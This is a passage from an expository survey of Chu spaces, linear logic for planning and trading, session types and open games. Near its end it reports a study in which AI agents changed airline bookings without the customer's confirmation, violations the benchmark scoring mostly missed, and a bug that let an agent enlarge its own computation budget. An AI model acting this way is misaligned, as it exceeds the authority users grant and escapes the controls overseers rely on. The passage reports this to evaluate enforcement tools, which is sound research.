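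Pratt takes these entries as basic and derives all other interaction from them. One event comes before another if every state that records the second also records the first. For example, Anna's ride comes before Ben's if every column with a 1 for Ben also has a 1 for Anna. A mind can pass from one state to another if the new state records every event that the old one did.

A good reason to start with the table is that it contains information that the order of events leaves out. Suppose there is only one ticket, so Anna or Ben can ride, but not both. Neither ride comes before the other, which is also true when they ride independently. The order of events is the same in both cases, but the tables differ.

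But this doesn't answer Descartes's critics, who wanted to know how a physical event could affect a mind. The table only records which events affect which states. The order Pratt derives is also weaker than causation. If the barometer falls before every storm, his rule puts the fall before the storm, even though the fall doesn't cause the storm.

The construction is not specific to minds. Pratt says that pet rocks and electrons have the same machinery, and swapping the rows and columns gives an equally good table. On his web page, he gives a table whose rows are strings of letters in a text editor and whose columns are positions in the string. Deleting the first letter of "cat" sends this string forward to "at", and sends positions 1 and 2 of the new string back to positions 2 and 3 of the old one. Pratt counts the strings as mental and the positions as physical, so the mental side in this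 example is the rows instead of the columns.

### Information at a distance

We can learn about a room from a thermometer because the two are connected. In *Information Flow* (1997), Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman developed channel theory to describe such connections. It uses tables whose rows are particular things, or tokens, and whose columns are their properties, or types. De Paiva and Pratt call channel theory an independent rediscovery of Chu spaces.

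To connect thermometers to rooms, we need a third table whose rows are occasions when a particular thermometer hangs in a particular room. One morphism sends each occasion to its thermometer, and another sends it to its room. If the room is hot on every occasion when the thermometer reads over 30 degrees, someone who sees such a reading can infer that the room is hot.

Laws like this begin with "for every row", so they are not flow formulas. As van Benthem explains, they pass backward along a morphism but not forward. If every thermometer that reads over 30 also reads over 20, the same is true on every occasion. But if no thermometer hanging in a room ever reads over 60, a thermometer in an oven still might. The law is reliable only for thermometers involved in some occasion. Barwise and Seligman call these thermometers normal tokens. Van Benthem's theorem shows that this limitation comes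 from the definition of a morphism. The theory shows where an inference from a distance is safe, but physics still has to supply the connection between readings and temperatures.

Fields and Glazebrook (2018), in *A mosaic of Chu spaces and Channel Theory*, use channels to describe how people recognise objects. Someone who sees a dog, loses sight of it and then sees a dog again must decide whether it is the same one. In their account, perception first collects visible features into an "object file", then assigns a category, identifies an individual, and links the sightings into a history. They represent these steps with tables and morphisms. The dog also belongs to two hierarchies, as a kind of animal and as a whole with parts. Fields and Glazebrook note that some people with high-functioning autism have trouble with parts and wholes but are good at abstraction, which suggests that the two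 abilities are separate.

That evidence comes from psychology, not from the tables. Fields and Glazebrook say they "re-describe" perception to make its dualities explicit, which by itself is a restatement. To be an insight, the description would have to do more, such as predict which mistakes people make when they track an object.

### Three values for quantum systems

In his 1995 paper, Pratt also argued that if the entries are complex numbers, his rule for deriving interactions becomes the inner product, which physicists use to calculate probabilities in quantum mechanics. This is an analogy and not a theorem about quantum systems.

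Samson Abramsky later proved a more definite result, which Buffenoir (2025) summarises in *The logic of quantum mechanics*. The rows of the table are the states of a quantum system, the columns are yes-or-no questions that an experiment can test, and each entry is the probability of a yes. For systems whose Hilbert space (the space of vectors that represents their states) has more than two dimensions, the Chu morphisms that never merge two states are exactly the physical symmetries. This holds even though the definition of a Chu morphism doesn't involve vectors or complex numbers. Part of the result was already known, because Eugene Wigner had proved in 1931 that maps which preserve quantum probabilities are symmetries of this kind.

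Abramsky then reduced the number of values to three: definitely yes, definitely no and maybe. All probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 become "maybe", and the morphisms are still exactly the physical symmetries. The general embedding theorem would have used a separate value for every arrow. Showing that three values are enough requires facts about quantum systems, so this result has physical content that the general theorem lacks.

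Buffenoir uses the same three values to rebuild quantum theory from experiments. The rows start as ways of preparing a system and the columns as tests. Two preparations count as the same state if they give the same entry for every test. This line of work goes back to 1936, when Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic of quantum properties. Their approach had difficulty with composite systems, because the usual ways of combining two such logics leave out entangled states, in which the parts are correlated in ways that separate descriptions of them can't capture.

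Buffenoir therefore starts by requiring a way of combining systems and an operation called a star involution. He derives three typical quantum features from this framework. Shared instructions can't explain some correlations between distant systems, a test's result can depend on which other tests accompany it, and no procedure can broadcast an arbitrary state to several recipients. The resulting state spaces are closely related to those of quantum mechanics, though he doesn't assume a Hilbert space at the start.

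These derivations are worth more than another embedding, but they use more than plain Chu spaces. Buffenoir also puts an order on the three values, with "indeterminate" below both "yes" and "no", and uses it to define mixtures of preparations. Chu's construction doesn't use any such order.

### Verdict

Pratt's programme produced strong theorems about Chu spaces but only a few about the things they represent. Full completeness is an exact and difficult result, but it is about linear logic. Universality is uninformative about the things represented, since a framework that accommodates every small category rules nothing out, and the accounts of mind and perception are restatements. Van Benthem's theorem is informative because it determines which powers must carry over from one interaction to another. Abramsky's three-value theorem is also informative, as is the calculation of Allen's thirteen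 relations, on a much smaller scale. These last two results depend on choosing a small set of values that suits the subject, and the general theory includes no method for choosing them.

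## Linear logic for plans, trades and abilities, from 1993

The vending machine example in linear logic is a small plan for getting tea by putting in a coin. Artificial intelligence researchers began to use linear logic for planning in the 1990s, and later for trades, auctions and the use of tools.

### Plans as proofs

A planner looks for actions that lead from a given situation to a goal. In ordinary logic, it is easy to state what an action changes, but one must also state what it leaves unchanged. This is known as the frame problem. If Ben's window at home is open and he buys tea, the window is still open, but that doesn't follow without a premise that buying tea has no effect on windows. Such premises are called frame axioms. With 20 actions and 100 facts, the description needs nearly 2,000 of them if each action changes only a few facts. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021) points out that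 writing them for every action becomes infeasible as a system grows.

Linear logic treats an action as an implication that uses up some facts and produces others. Suppose Ben is at the shop with a coin. He has two actions available:

- buy: shop ⊗ coin ⊸ shop ⊗ tea
- walk: shop ⊸ home

The fact that Ben is at the shop is on both sides of "buy" because he has to be there and is still there afterwards. This proof shows that he can end up at home with tea and an open window:

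1. shop, coin, buy ⊢ shop ⊗ tea
2. shop ⊗ tea, walk ⊢ home ⊗ tea
3. shop, coin, buy, walk ⊢ home ⊗ tea (a cut joins lines 1 and 2)
4. window, shop, coin, buy, walk ⊢ window ⊗ home ⊗ tea (the right rule for ⊗ adds window ⊢ window)

The plan is to buy and then walk. The other order fails because walking uses up the fact that Ben is at the shop. The fact about the window is used only at line 4, and the same step would carry any number of other unaffected facts without frame axioms.

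Masseron, Tollu and Vauzeilles had been publishing on this idea since 1990. Their *Generating Plans in Linear Logic* (1993) has a theorem that matches proofs with sequences of actions, using only Girard's logic. Proofs can also describe branching plans. If the shop might be out of tea and sell Ben coffee instead, buying produces tea ⊕ coffee, and the left rule for ⊕ requires a plan for each case. *A Resourceful Reframing of Behavior Trees* (2018) notes that linear proofs can describe recursive plans too.

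### A trade between two people

Harland and Winikoff (2002), in *Agent Negotiation as Proof Search in Linear Logic*, describe an agent by an implication from what it requires to what it supplies. They also suggest tagging goods with their owners. Suppose Anna has bread and Ben has cheese, and write bread@Anna for "Anna has the bread". They agree on a deal with two halves:

(bread@Anna ⊸ bread@Ben) ⊗ (cheese@Ben ⊸ cheese@Anna)

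The proof that the deal works is short:

1. bread@Anna, bread@Anna ⊸ bread@Ben ⊢ bread@Ben
2. cheese@Ben, cheese@Ben ⊸ cheese@Anna ⊢ cheese@Anna
3. The right rule for ⊗ pools the premises of lines 1 and 2 and gives bread@Ben ⊗ cheese@Anna.
4. The left rule for ⊗ joins the two implications into the deal, so bread@Anna, cheese@Ben, deal ⊢ bread@Ben ⊗ cheese@Anna.

Ben can't take the bread and keep the cheese, because without weakening a proof has to use both halves of the deal. Porello and Endriss, in *Modelling Multilateral Negotiation in Linear Logic*, write swaps the same way but mostly allow weakening, so that people can ignore goods they don't need. The same premises then also prove bread@Ben ⊗ cheese@Ben, since a proof may ignore Ben's half of the deal.

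If Anna will hand over her bread only after she has the cheese, and Ben will hand over his cheese only after he has the bread, neither implication can be used and the trade has no proof. *A Logic for Policy Based Resource Exchanges in Multiagent Systems* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2024) adds a connective for promises made in return for other promises. The connective's rules add up everything the parties demand and everything they offer, and if the totals match, all the transfers go ahead together.

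This also handles circular trades. In one example, Alice will give a kiwi for a lemon, Bob a mandarin for a kiwi, and Carl a lemon for a mandarin. The three can trade together, although no two of them could trade on their own. The totals also show when someone cheats by giving one kiwi and collecting a lemon for it from each of two people. Adding the cut rule lets someone promise a lemon they will receive only later in the same exchange.

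### When no agent can finish alone

Longer chains of trades take some searching to find. Harland and Winikoff borrow an example from Michael Fisher in which agent A needs clothing and food. Agent C gives clothing away, B gives jewels for clothing and food for money, and A will pay money for jewels. One set of clothing goes to A, and another is traded for jewels, then money, then food. A single proof gives this whole chain, but the prover needs access to everybody's offers.

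Küngas and Matskin (2005), in *Partial Deduction for Linear Logic*, let each agent apply its own abilities to a problem and pass on whatever it can't solve. If an agent has A ⊗ C, needs G, and can turn A into B, it may replace the problem A ⊗ C ⊢ G with B ⊗ C ⊢ G. It can also work backward, replacing the goal B ⊗ C with the goal A ⊗ C, and in both cases C stays the same.

In the paper's example, a traveller wants to book a flight. The traveller knows the two cities and can turn them into a schedule, which leaves the problem schedule ⊢ booking. The traveller can also look up a password for a given website. The airline supplies its website as !site, because any number of customers can use it. If the airline can turn a schedule and a password into a booking, the two agents can complete the booking together.

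Küngas and Matskin prove that each step is a valid inference in linear logic. A valid step can still be a bad move because it uses up something the agent needed for a different solution, so the search has to keep track of the alternatives. They call this "symbolic negotiation" and contrast it with game-theoretic negotiation, but the rules in this paper cover only cooperation, where agents look for a way to help one another and don't bargain.

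### Auctions and payments

In a combinatorial auction, people bid on bundles of goods. This helps a bidder who wants a cup and saucer but has no use for either alone. Porello and Endriss (2010), in *Modelling Combinatorial Auctions in Linear Logic*, write bids as implications from goods to money. If u is one euro and u³ is u ⊗ u ⊗ u, Anna can offer 1 euro for two cups and 3 for a cup and saucer:

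(cup@Anna ⊗ cup@Anna ⊸ u) ⊗ (cup@Anna ⊗ saucer@Anna ⊸ u³)

With two cups and a saucer she still pays only 3 euros, because one cup can't count towards both bundles. With three cups and a saucer she pays 4 euros. If she wanted at most one of the bundles, she would replace the ⊗ between the two offers with &.

For each item, the auctioneer also needs a formula that assigns it to one bidder, such as (cup ⊸ cup@Anna) & (cup ⊸ cup@Ben). A revenue of k euros is possible exactly when uᵏ can be proved from the goods, these formulas and the bids, and the proof shows who gets what. Suppose there are two cups and a saucer, and Ben bids 2 euros for one cup. Then u⁵ can be proved but u⁶ cannot. In the proof of u⁵, Anna gets a cup and the saucer, and Ben gets the other cup.

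Porello and Endriss's paper on negotiation uses similar formulas to express how much agents value what they have. A deal is individually rational if side payments can leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. In one example, a deal changes three agents' values from 2, 1 and 6 to 15, 10 and 5. The third agent loses 1, but if the first pays it 6 and the second pays it 2, all three gain.

They prove that, with whole-number values, a deal is individually rational exactly when it raises the total by at least one unit. So if the total starts k units below its maximum, agents who keep making rational deals while any remain will reach the maximum in at most k deals, whichever ones they choose. Earlier work on resource allocation had already shown this, apart from the whole-number bound. The theorem doesn't help anyone find a good deal, because it guarantees one by counting a move straight to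 the best allocation as a single deal, however many people and goods that involves.

### Screwdrivers and rowboats

Porello and Troquard (2015), in *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic*, add a record of who does what. They write EₐA for "agent a brings about A", with these main principles:

- EₐA ⊸ A: what an agent brings about is there to use.
- EₐA ⊗ EₐB ⊸ Eₐ(A ⊗ B): an agent who brings about A and B separately brings about both together.
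- If A is provable without premises, EₐA leads to a contradiction, because nobody brings about what holds anyway.

Tools count as agents too. A screwdriver brings about screw ⊗ force ⊸ tight and, like the vending machine that held a single cup of tea, works only once. So two screws and two people applying force yield only one tight screw, which is right if everything happens at once.

A screwdriver can be used many times, but it eventually wears out. So instead of allowing unlimited copying, Porello and Troquard use & to offer a choice between one use, two uses in a row, and so on up to a limit, such as the 10,000 screws covered by a warranty. A bench grinder can then be described as a tool that turns a screwdriver with 50 uses left into one with 7,000. Uses in a row require a second version of ⊗ in which order matters, because A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A are equivalent under the ordinary one.

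With the principle about combining actions, a formula can specify who must cooperate. A one-person rowboat moves only if the same agent pulls both oars, so its formula requires Eₓ(left ⊗ right) for some agent x. If Anna pulls one oar and Ben the other, no rule combines their actions into one agent's action, so the boat doesn't move. A crosscut saw instead requires two different agents.

### How hard it is to find a proof

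The difficulty depends on which connectives a problem uses. Porello and Endriss list most of the known results:

| Formulas allowed | Deciding whether a proof exists |
|---|---|
| ⊗, ⅋, ⊸ and negation | NP-complete |
| The same with & and ⊕ | PSPACE-complete |
| Bundles of goods and reusable conversions between them | Ackermann-complete |
| All of propositional linear logic | undecidable |

In the first row, a proof without cuts uses each connective once, so it is short and easy to check. Finding it can be hard because each ⊗ requires dividing the premises correctly. In the second row, & gives each branch its own copy of the premises, so proofs can become exponentially long. A search can still use only polynomial memory by examining one branch at a time. When ! is added, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a proof exists.

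The third row, on plans whose actions can be repeated, comes from Petri nets. The net has a place for each kind of fact or good, with one token per copy, and each action removes some tokens and adds others. A plan exists exactly when the net can get from the starting arrangement of tokens to the goal. Ernst Mayr published an algorithm for this reachability problem in 1981, but the problem's exact difficulty remained open for another forty years.

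*Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) gave an upper bound based on the Ackermann function, and *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) showed that the bound can't be substantially improved. Repeated doubling gives exponentials, repeated exponentials give towers of exponentials, and so on. The Ackermann function eventually outgrows every function in this sequence. If the number of kinds of token is fixed, the 2019 bound stays at one level of the sequence, but each extra kind raises it a level. Work on better algorithms continues, as in *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026).

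### Competition from planners and auction software

STRIPS, a planner from 1971, already listed the facts each action deletes and adds, and left all other facts unchanged. Linear logic didn't replace the planners of its time, but it explained why this method is sound. It wasn't the only logic that could. *A General Framework For Lazy Functional Logic Programming With Algebraic Polymorphic Types* describes an approach by Steffen Hölldobler's group that also avoids frame axioms by treating actions as changes to a collection of facts. For auctions, Porello and Endriss extended existing bidding languages to goods that come in several identical copies. They say they don't propose linear logic for computing winners, which still takes specialised optimisation algorithms.

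Dixon, Smaill and Tsang (2009), in *Plans, Actions and Dialogue using Linear Logic*, implemented agents that make plans, carry them out, talk to each other and cope with unexpected failures. More recent work often uses an ordinary planner to find a plan and logic to check it. *Proof-Carrying Plans* (2020) does this with a related resource logic, automatically turning a planner's output into a proof that the plan is sound. Researchers still use linear logic for trades, including Ceragioli and colleagues, who leave real applications such as exchanges of crypto-assets to future work.

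### Verdict

This work gives a clear account of resources. A plan that works with some resources still works when unrelated ones are present, and two plans that use separate resources can be carried out side by side. Properties of the parts therefore guarantee something about the whole, though planners had relied on this before. The link to Petri nets also let researchers apply theorems from one field in another. Ceragioli and colleagues used it to show that an algorithm can always decide whether a circular trade is possible. But none of this reduced the computation needed to find plans or auction winners.

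Linear logic handles preference and strategy poorly. The proof that Anna and Ben can swap is the same whether they want to or not. Values can be added as extra premises, but the logic only adds them up. It doesn't capture that Anna might bid less than a cup and saucer are worth to her, or hold out for a better price because she expects Ben to give in. Porello and Endriss take each bid as given and leave the question of how to get honest bids to game theory.

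## Linear logic as a type system for communication, 1993 to 2026

In the work on plans and trades, a proof sets out what people will do before any of them acts. Another line of research treats a proof as a running program that exchanges messages with other programs. Programmers want to know that each program will send what the others expect and that the programs won't wait for each other forever. Testing is an unreliable way to check this, because a fault may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. A type system, a set of rules for checking a program without running it, can rule out both problems.

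### From functions to processes

Computer scientists usually read proofs in intuitionistic logic as functions. A cut then feeds the output of one function into another, so the two proofs have different roles. Abramsky (1993) pointed out in *Computational interpretations of linear logic* that this reading doesn't suit full linear logic. Since A^⊥⊥ = A, a cut between a proof of A and a proof of A^⊥ is symmetric, and neither proof is the input of the other. Abramsky needed an operation in which order makes no difference, and chose parallel composition, in which two processes run side by side and communicate.

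The processes behave like molecules in a solution, which react when they meet. Each name in the notation occurs exactly twice, and Abramsky reads the two occurrences as the ends of a channel that works only once. If a channel x has t at one end and u at the other, x disappears and t connects directly to u. Many reactions can happen at once, but the result is always the same, apart from the choice of names. Every computation ends.

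Abramsky and others then translated proofs into the π-calculus, Robin Milner's language for processes that send each other channels along channels. In these translations, a process with a channel of type A ⊗ B sends a pair of new channels along it, one for A and one for B. Meanwhile, Kohei Honda had introduced session types, in which a single channel carries a whole conversation and the channel's type changes as the conversation proceeds. Linear logic inspired Honda, but his system did not connect sending and receiving with ⊗ and ⅋.

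Caires and Pfenning (2010), in *Session Types as Intuitionistic Linear Propositions*, found the connection between linear logic and session types. They read A ⊗ B as the type of a process that sends a channel of type A, then continues as B on the original channel. Wadler (2014), in *Propositions as sessions*, thinks the discovery may have taken sixteen years because this reading of ⊗ looks unnatural. A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A should be equivalent, but sending an A and continuing as B is different from sending a B and continuing as A. The two types are still equivalent in the sense that a short intermediary process can receive messages in one order and pass them on in the other.

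### A dictionary

Wadler had first presented his version in 2012. It uses full linear logic, where Caires and Pfenning used the intuitionistic form with one formula on the right. The two agree on the main entries:

| Linear logic | Communication |
|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | send a new channel that supplies an A, then continue as B |
| A ⅋ B | receive a channel and act as A on it, then continue as B |
| A ⊸ B | receive a channel that supplies an A, then continue as B |
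| A ⊕ B | select A or B, then continue accordingly |
| A & B | offer A and B, then continue as the other side selects |
| !A | run a server that gives each client its own A |
| ?A | act as any number of clients, including none |
| 1 and ⊥ | close the channel, and wait for it to close |
| A ⊢ A | forward messages between two channels |
| cut | connect two processes by a private channel |
| cut elimination | the two processes communicate |

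The two ends of a channel always have dual types, so one end sends whenever the other receives. *A Semantics for Propositions as Sessions* (2015) notes that without the ban on freely copying and discarding channels, types could not guarantee that a channel carries the expected messages. For example, if a customer gave copies of one channel to two programs and each began by sending a product name, the shop would receive a second name when it expected a card number.

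### Buying tea

Wadler adapts an example from Caires and Pfenning in which a customer buys tea online. The customer sends the name of a product and a card number, and the shop sends back a receipt. The two ends of the channel have these types:

Buy = Name ⊗ (Credit ⊗ (Receipt^⊥ ⅋ ⊥))

Sell = Name^⊥ ⅋ (Credit^⊥ ⅋ (Receipt ⊗ 1))

Applying the rules for negation to Buy gives Sell, so a cut can connect a buyer to a seller. Eliminating the cut runs the purchase:

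| Step | Buyer's end afterwards | Seller's end afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer sends "tea" | Credit ⊗ (Receipt^⊥ ⅋ ⊥) | Credit^⊥ ⅋ (Receipt ⊗ 1) |
| Buyer sends a card number | Receipt^⊥ ⅋ ⊥ | Receipt ⊗ 1 |
| Seller sends a receipt | ⊥ | 1 |
| Seller closes the channel | none | none |

The types get shorter as the conversation proceeds, and the two in each row are duals. A seller that receives the card number before the name has a type that isn't the dual of Buy, so the cut rule doesn't apply. A buyer that stops after sending the card number has no type, because without weakening it can't leave the receipt unused.

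Strictly speaking, the buyer creates a new channel and sends that to the seller, rather than the word "tea" itself. It also starts a small process that only transmits "tea" along the new channel. The card number and the receipt travel the same way.

The shop can also quote prices. A quote has the type Name^⊥ ⅋ (Price ⊗ 1), and a shop of type Sell & Quote lets each customer choose a service first. A shop of type !(Sell & Quote) can serve any number of customers. If one wants to buy and another wants a price, contraction copies the shop, and each customer talks to a separate copy. If nobody comes, weakening removes the shop.

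### Why nobody waits for ever

A deadlock occurs when processes wait for one another. Dual types prevent this on a single channel but not across two. Suppose Anna's program waits for a message on channel x and then sends one on channel y, while Ben's waits for a message on y and then sends one on x. The types match on each channel, but both programs wait forever.

The cut rule excludes this pair, because a cut connects two processes by exactly one channel. Each cut joins two separate networks with one new channel, so it can't create a loop, and a network of n processes therefore has n − 1 channels. If the network has no outside connections and each process is ready to act on one of its channels, two processes must be ready to act on the same channel, because there are more processes than channels. Their types on that channel are dual, so they can communicate.

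Communication could still create a loop, since processes send each other new channels. The rule for ⊗ prevents this by requiring separate resources for A and B, as when the restaurant manager had to divide the 17 euros between the courses. The process that supplies the new channel and the process that continues the conversation cannot share any channels. When the purchase is over, the seller's program has three channels, one each to the processes that transmit "tea", transmit the card number and collect the receipt. These three processes are not connected to each other.

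Servers and forwarding complicate the argument but do not change the result. In *Linear Logic Propositions as Session Types*, Caires, Pfenning and Toninho prove that a typed process without outside connections has finished, can take another step, or consists only of servers waiting for clients. Communication also terminates because cut elimination does, although this may fail with recursion.

Wadler used the result to rule out deadlock in an existing functional language with session types, designed by Simon Gay and Vasco Vasconcelos. He replaced its instructions for opening channels with one that creates a channel and starts a program at each end. Programs in the revised language translate into proofs, so they can't deadlock either.

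### Harmless networks that the rule excludes

Many networks with loops would work correctly. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) describes one from federated learning, in which several computers help to train a shared model. A store sends the current model to the computers, each computer sends an update to an aggregator, and the aggregator sends the combined result back to the store. The messages travel in a ring, and none of the participants gets stuck because the store begins by sending. But once cuts have connected the store to a computer and that computer to the aggregator, no cut can add the channel from the aggregator to the store, because the two already belong to the same network.

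The cut rule also excludes races, where the outcome depends on whose message arrives first, as when two customers try to book the last seat on a plane. A server of type !A gives each customer a fresh copy of itself, and the copies can't share a changing record of which seats are left, so the basic system can't describe an ordinary booking office.

Wadler considers two ways of relaxing the cut rule. The first adds MIX (A ⊗ B ⊢ A ⅋ B), which lets two processes run without a channel between them. This is safe because putting two networks side by side doesn't create a loop. The second, Binary Cut, connects two processes by two channels, which amounts to assuming the converse, A ⅋ B ⊢ A ⊗ B. It allows both Anna and Ben's deadlock and races.

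With both rules, A ⊗ B and A ⅋ B can be derived from each other, much as the two coincide in the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces. Abramsky, Gay and Rajagopal Nagarajan showed in 1996 that the whole π-calculus, including the processes that deadlock, can be translated into such a system. So the safety of typed processes depends on keeping A ⅋ B from implying A ⊗ B. This gives par, which Girard called the most hidden connective, a practical meaning. A process that receives a channel may use it together with its other channels only because the sender had to keep its own two sides separate.

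### Ways to allow more

Loops are safe if the communications in them happen in a consistent order. Wadler mentions a 1998 system in which Eijiro Sumii and Naoki Kobayashi attached time tags to communications, an idea later called priorities. In the simplest form, a process must use its channels in the order of their tags. Anna's program requires x before y and Ben's requires y before x, so no choice of tags works for both. In the ring, the store's message can come first, the update second and the combined result third, an order every process can follow. But the tags are added to the types, and the guarantee no longer comes from cut elimination alone.

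Multiparty session types, which Honda, Nobuko Yoshida and Marco Carbone introduced in 2008, start from a description of the whole conversation. Each participant's type is a projection of this description that keeps only the messages the participant sends or receives. In a version of the ring with two computers p and q, the aggregator's type is to receive an update from p and then one from q, send the store either a standard or a weighted result, and repeat. Participants can be connected in a loop because the description contains an order in which everyone can act. In 2014 Wadler left open whether the correspondence with linear logic extends to these types.

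Changing one participant later can be risky. If messages wait in queues, the aggregator can safely read q's update before p's. But Li and colleagues note that if the aggregator stops accepting q's updates and the other participants stay the same, the system can deadlock. No algorithm can decide in general which replacements are safe. Li and colleagues have a language model propose replacements, which are checked against the rules as it writes them. Between 95.6% and 99.5% of the results were valid, depending on the model.

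Dependent session types address a different limitation. They don't bring back loops or races, but they control what the messages contain. Fu, Xi and Das (2025), in *Dependent Session Types for Verified Concurrent Programming*, start from the usual session type for a queue of items of type A:

Queue = (A ⊸ Queue) & (1 ⊕ (A ⊗ Queue))

A queue's user chooses whether to insert an item or remove one. To insert, the user sends the item. To remove, the user waits for the queue to send one or, if it is empty, close. A stack, which returns the newest item instead of the oldest, has the same type. So does a useless program that closes as if it were empty whenever the user tries to remove an item.

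In Fu and colleagues' system, a queue's type includes the list of its items. Inserting v into a queue of type Queue(xs) adds v to the end of xs in the type. If the list begins with x, the queue must send x when asked to remove an item. The compiler checks this and then erases the lists, so they add no overhead when the program runs. Fu and colleagues build on Caires and Pfenning's version because Wadler's uses negation to match the two ends of a channel, and negation is awkward for types that refer to themselves, as Queue does.

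All these guarantees assume that every participant's program has passed the type checker. Fu and colleagues point out that an attacker can write a program in another language and ignore the protocol.

### Language models as participants

Programmers increasingly use language models as agents that send messages and operate tools, but nobody can type-check the models. Two papers from 2026 address this problem in different ways.

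Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, treat calls to a model as black boxes and prove facts only about the messages between them. The programmer writes a single chart of who sends what to whom, and a projection turns it into a separate program for each agent.

In the main example, a planner sends a plan to an executor, who carries it out and sends the result to an orchestrator. If the planner decides the plan needs review, a human reviewer also sends the orchestrator a critique. The executor and the reviewer may work at the same time, so the result can arrive before the critique. The orchestrator then needs to be told whether a critique is coming, and only the planner has that information. The projection therefore adds a message from the planner telling the others involved in the review which branch it took. Standard multiparty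 types avoid such messages by requiring participants who can't see a choice to behave consistently across its branches.

Sometimes extra messages are unavoidable. Suppose one agent tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and another has to take one step for each head. Only the first agent sees the coin, so it has to keep the second informed.

Bollig and colleagues prove that the separate programs do exactly what the chart describes, apart from the added messages, and that any partial run can be extended to a complete one. They checked their results in the proof assistant Lean. The guarantee also applies if a language model writes the chart during the run, as long as the chart is well formed and its types match, but it does not cover the quality of the plan. The cut rule would have ruled out this network because the planner, reviewer, orchestrator and executor form a loop. The method uses message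 sequence charts, a telecommunications standard, rather than linear logic.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that instead restricts what a model can do while it is running. Each of an agent's tools is legal only in certain states of a protocol. At each turn, the library shows the model only the tools that are legal in the protocol's current state. If the model calls any other tool, the call fails before it has any effect.

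Sikaroudi tested the library on 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers. Before changing a booking, the agent is supposed to describe the change and get an explicit "yes". The protocol has two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". Lookup tools are available in both states, but tools that change the database are available only in "confirmed". A customer's message moves the protocol to "confirmed" if it contains "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and to "chatting" otherwise. The simulated customers had instructions to push back when the agent first asked them to confirm a change, and to say yes only if it asked again.

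| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |

The Concordat agent was bound to score zero violations, because the library unlocks the tools by looking for the same words that Sikaroudi used to count violations. A customer who wrote "yes, but not that one" would also have unlocked them. The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the similar numbers of tasks passed, where neither difference is statistically significant. With cooperative customers, the standard agent using Haiku always waited for the "yes". The benchmark's own scoring missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run with difficult customers, 8 of the 13 tasks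 with an unconfirmed change still got full marks because the database ended up in the correct state.

The restriction caused some failures at first. In most of the Haiku runs that only the standard agent passed, the Concordat agent ended by handing a reluctant customer over to a human. Sikaroudi then told the agent to keep asking and tested gpt-4.1 with the new instructions, so its results are not directly comparable with Haiku's.

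Hardly any of this needs linear logic. The protocol is a finite-state machine, a set of states with arrows for the permitted actions. Concordat checks that every state can lead to a final one, which takes only a simple search of the diagram. With one agent and one customer, there is no loop to check for. Only the budgets are linear. An agent that hands work to another must give up part of its own computation allowance, so the two can't both use the same part. Concordat enforces this at run time instead of through types. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by transferring a negative amount to another agent.

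### Verdict

Session types provide the clearest guarantee about interaction in the subject. A programmer can check two programs separately, connect them if their types are dual, and know that they won't deadlock. Checking duality requires only the types, which can be much shorter than the programs, so it saves work and meets the second criterion of the test for insight. Game semantics had a similar theorem about winning strategies, but Wadler used the session-type result to correct the design of a programming language.

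Linear logic contributed less to the more practical systems. According to Li and colleagues, tools for multiparty session types exist for more than 30 programming languages, but those types get their guarantee from the description of the whole conversation. The 2026 systems for language models rely on charts and state machines.

The guarantee covers the form of a conversation but not the participants' aims. A shop that sends a receipt but never delivers the tea still follows its type, as does a customer who pays with a stolen card. The types also don't represent preferences, such as whether the customer would rather have the tea or the money.

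## Open games, 2016 to 2019: building games from parts

Game theory models preferences, which session types leave out, but economists usually analyse a game as a whole. In *Compositional Game Theory* (2016), Ghani, Hedges and colleagues introduced open games, which a modeller can join in sequence or side by side to make larger games.

### Why games resist assembly

Suppose one firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. The entrant's payoff comes first:

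| What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0, 2 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent fights | −1, −1 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent shares | 1, 1 |

The entrant's decision can't be solved on its own, because entering is right if the incumbent will share and wrong if it will fight. The best choice in one game may stop being best when another game follows it, whereas two well-typed programs stay well typed when connected. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (Ghani, Kupke and colleagues, 2017) gives the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma as another example. Several players can't be treated as one either, because a pair of maximisers need not behave like a single maximiser. If the two prisoners were one agent, they would both stay silent.

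### Goals as functions

Open games build on an idea that Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva developed in a series of papers from 2010. They describe a player by a selection function, which takes a decision problem and returns a choice. If X is the set of options and R the set of outcomes, a problem is a function k: X → R that gives the outcome of each option. A selection function therefore has the type (X → R) → X. The standard example is argmax, which picks an option with the highest payoff. Because of ties, it is often convenient to return all the best options:

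argmax(k) = {x : k(x) ≥ k(x′) for every x′ in X}

This definition works for any k, including one that depends on what other players do.

The outcomes don't have to be numbers. Suppose Anna and Ben each go to café A or café B, and the outcome for each is the café the other chose. The selection function fix(k) = {x : x = k(x)} describes someone who wants to be where the other person is, and {x : x ≠ k(x)} describes someone who wants to avoid them. The equilibria are both at A and both at B if both want company, and one person in each café if both want to avoid each other. If Anna wants company and Ben wants to avoid her, the game has no equilibrium in single choices and is equivalent to matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In *A generalisation of Nash's theorem with higher-order functionals*, Hedges (2013) extended Nash's existence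 theorem for randomised strategies to games defined by selection functions.

Selection functions can also be multiplied. Suppose a player with selection function ε chooses x, then a player with selection function δ sees x and chooses y, and the outcome is q(x, y). Their product is a play of the game, which we find in three steps:

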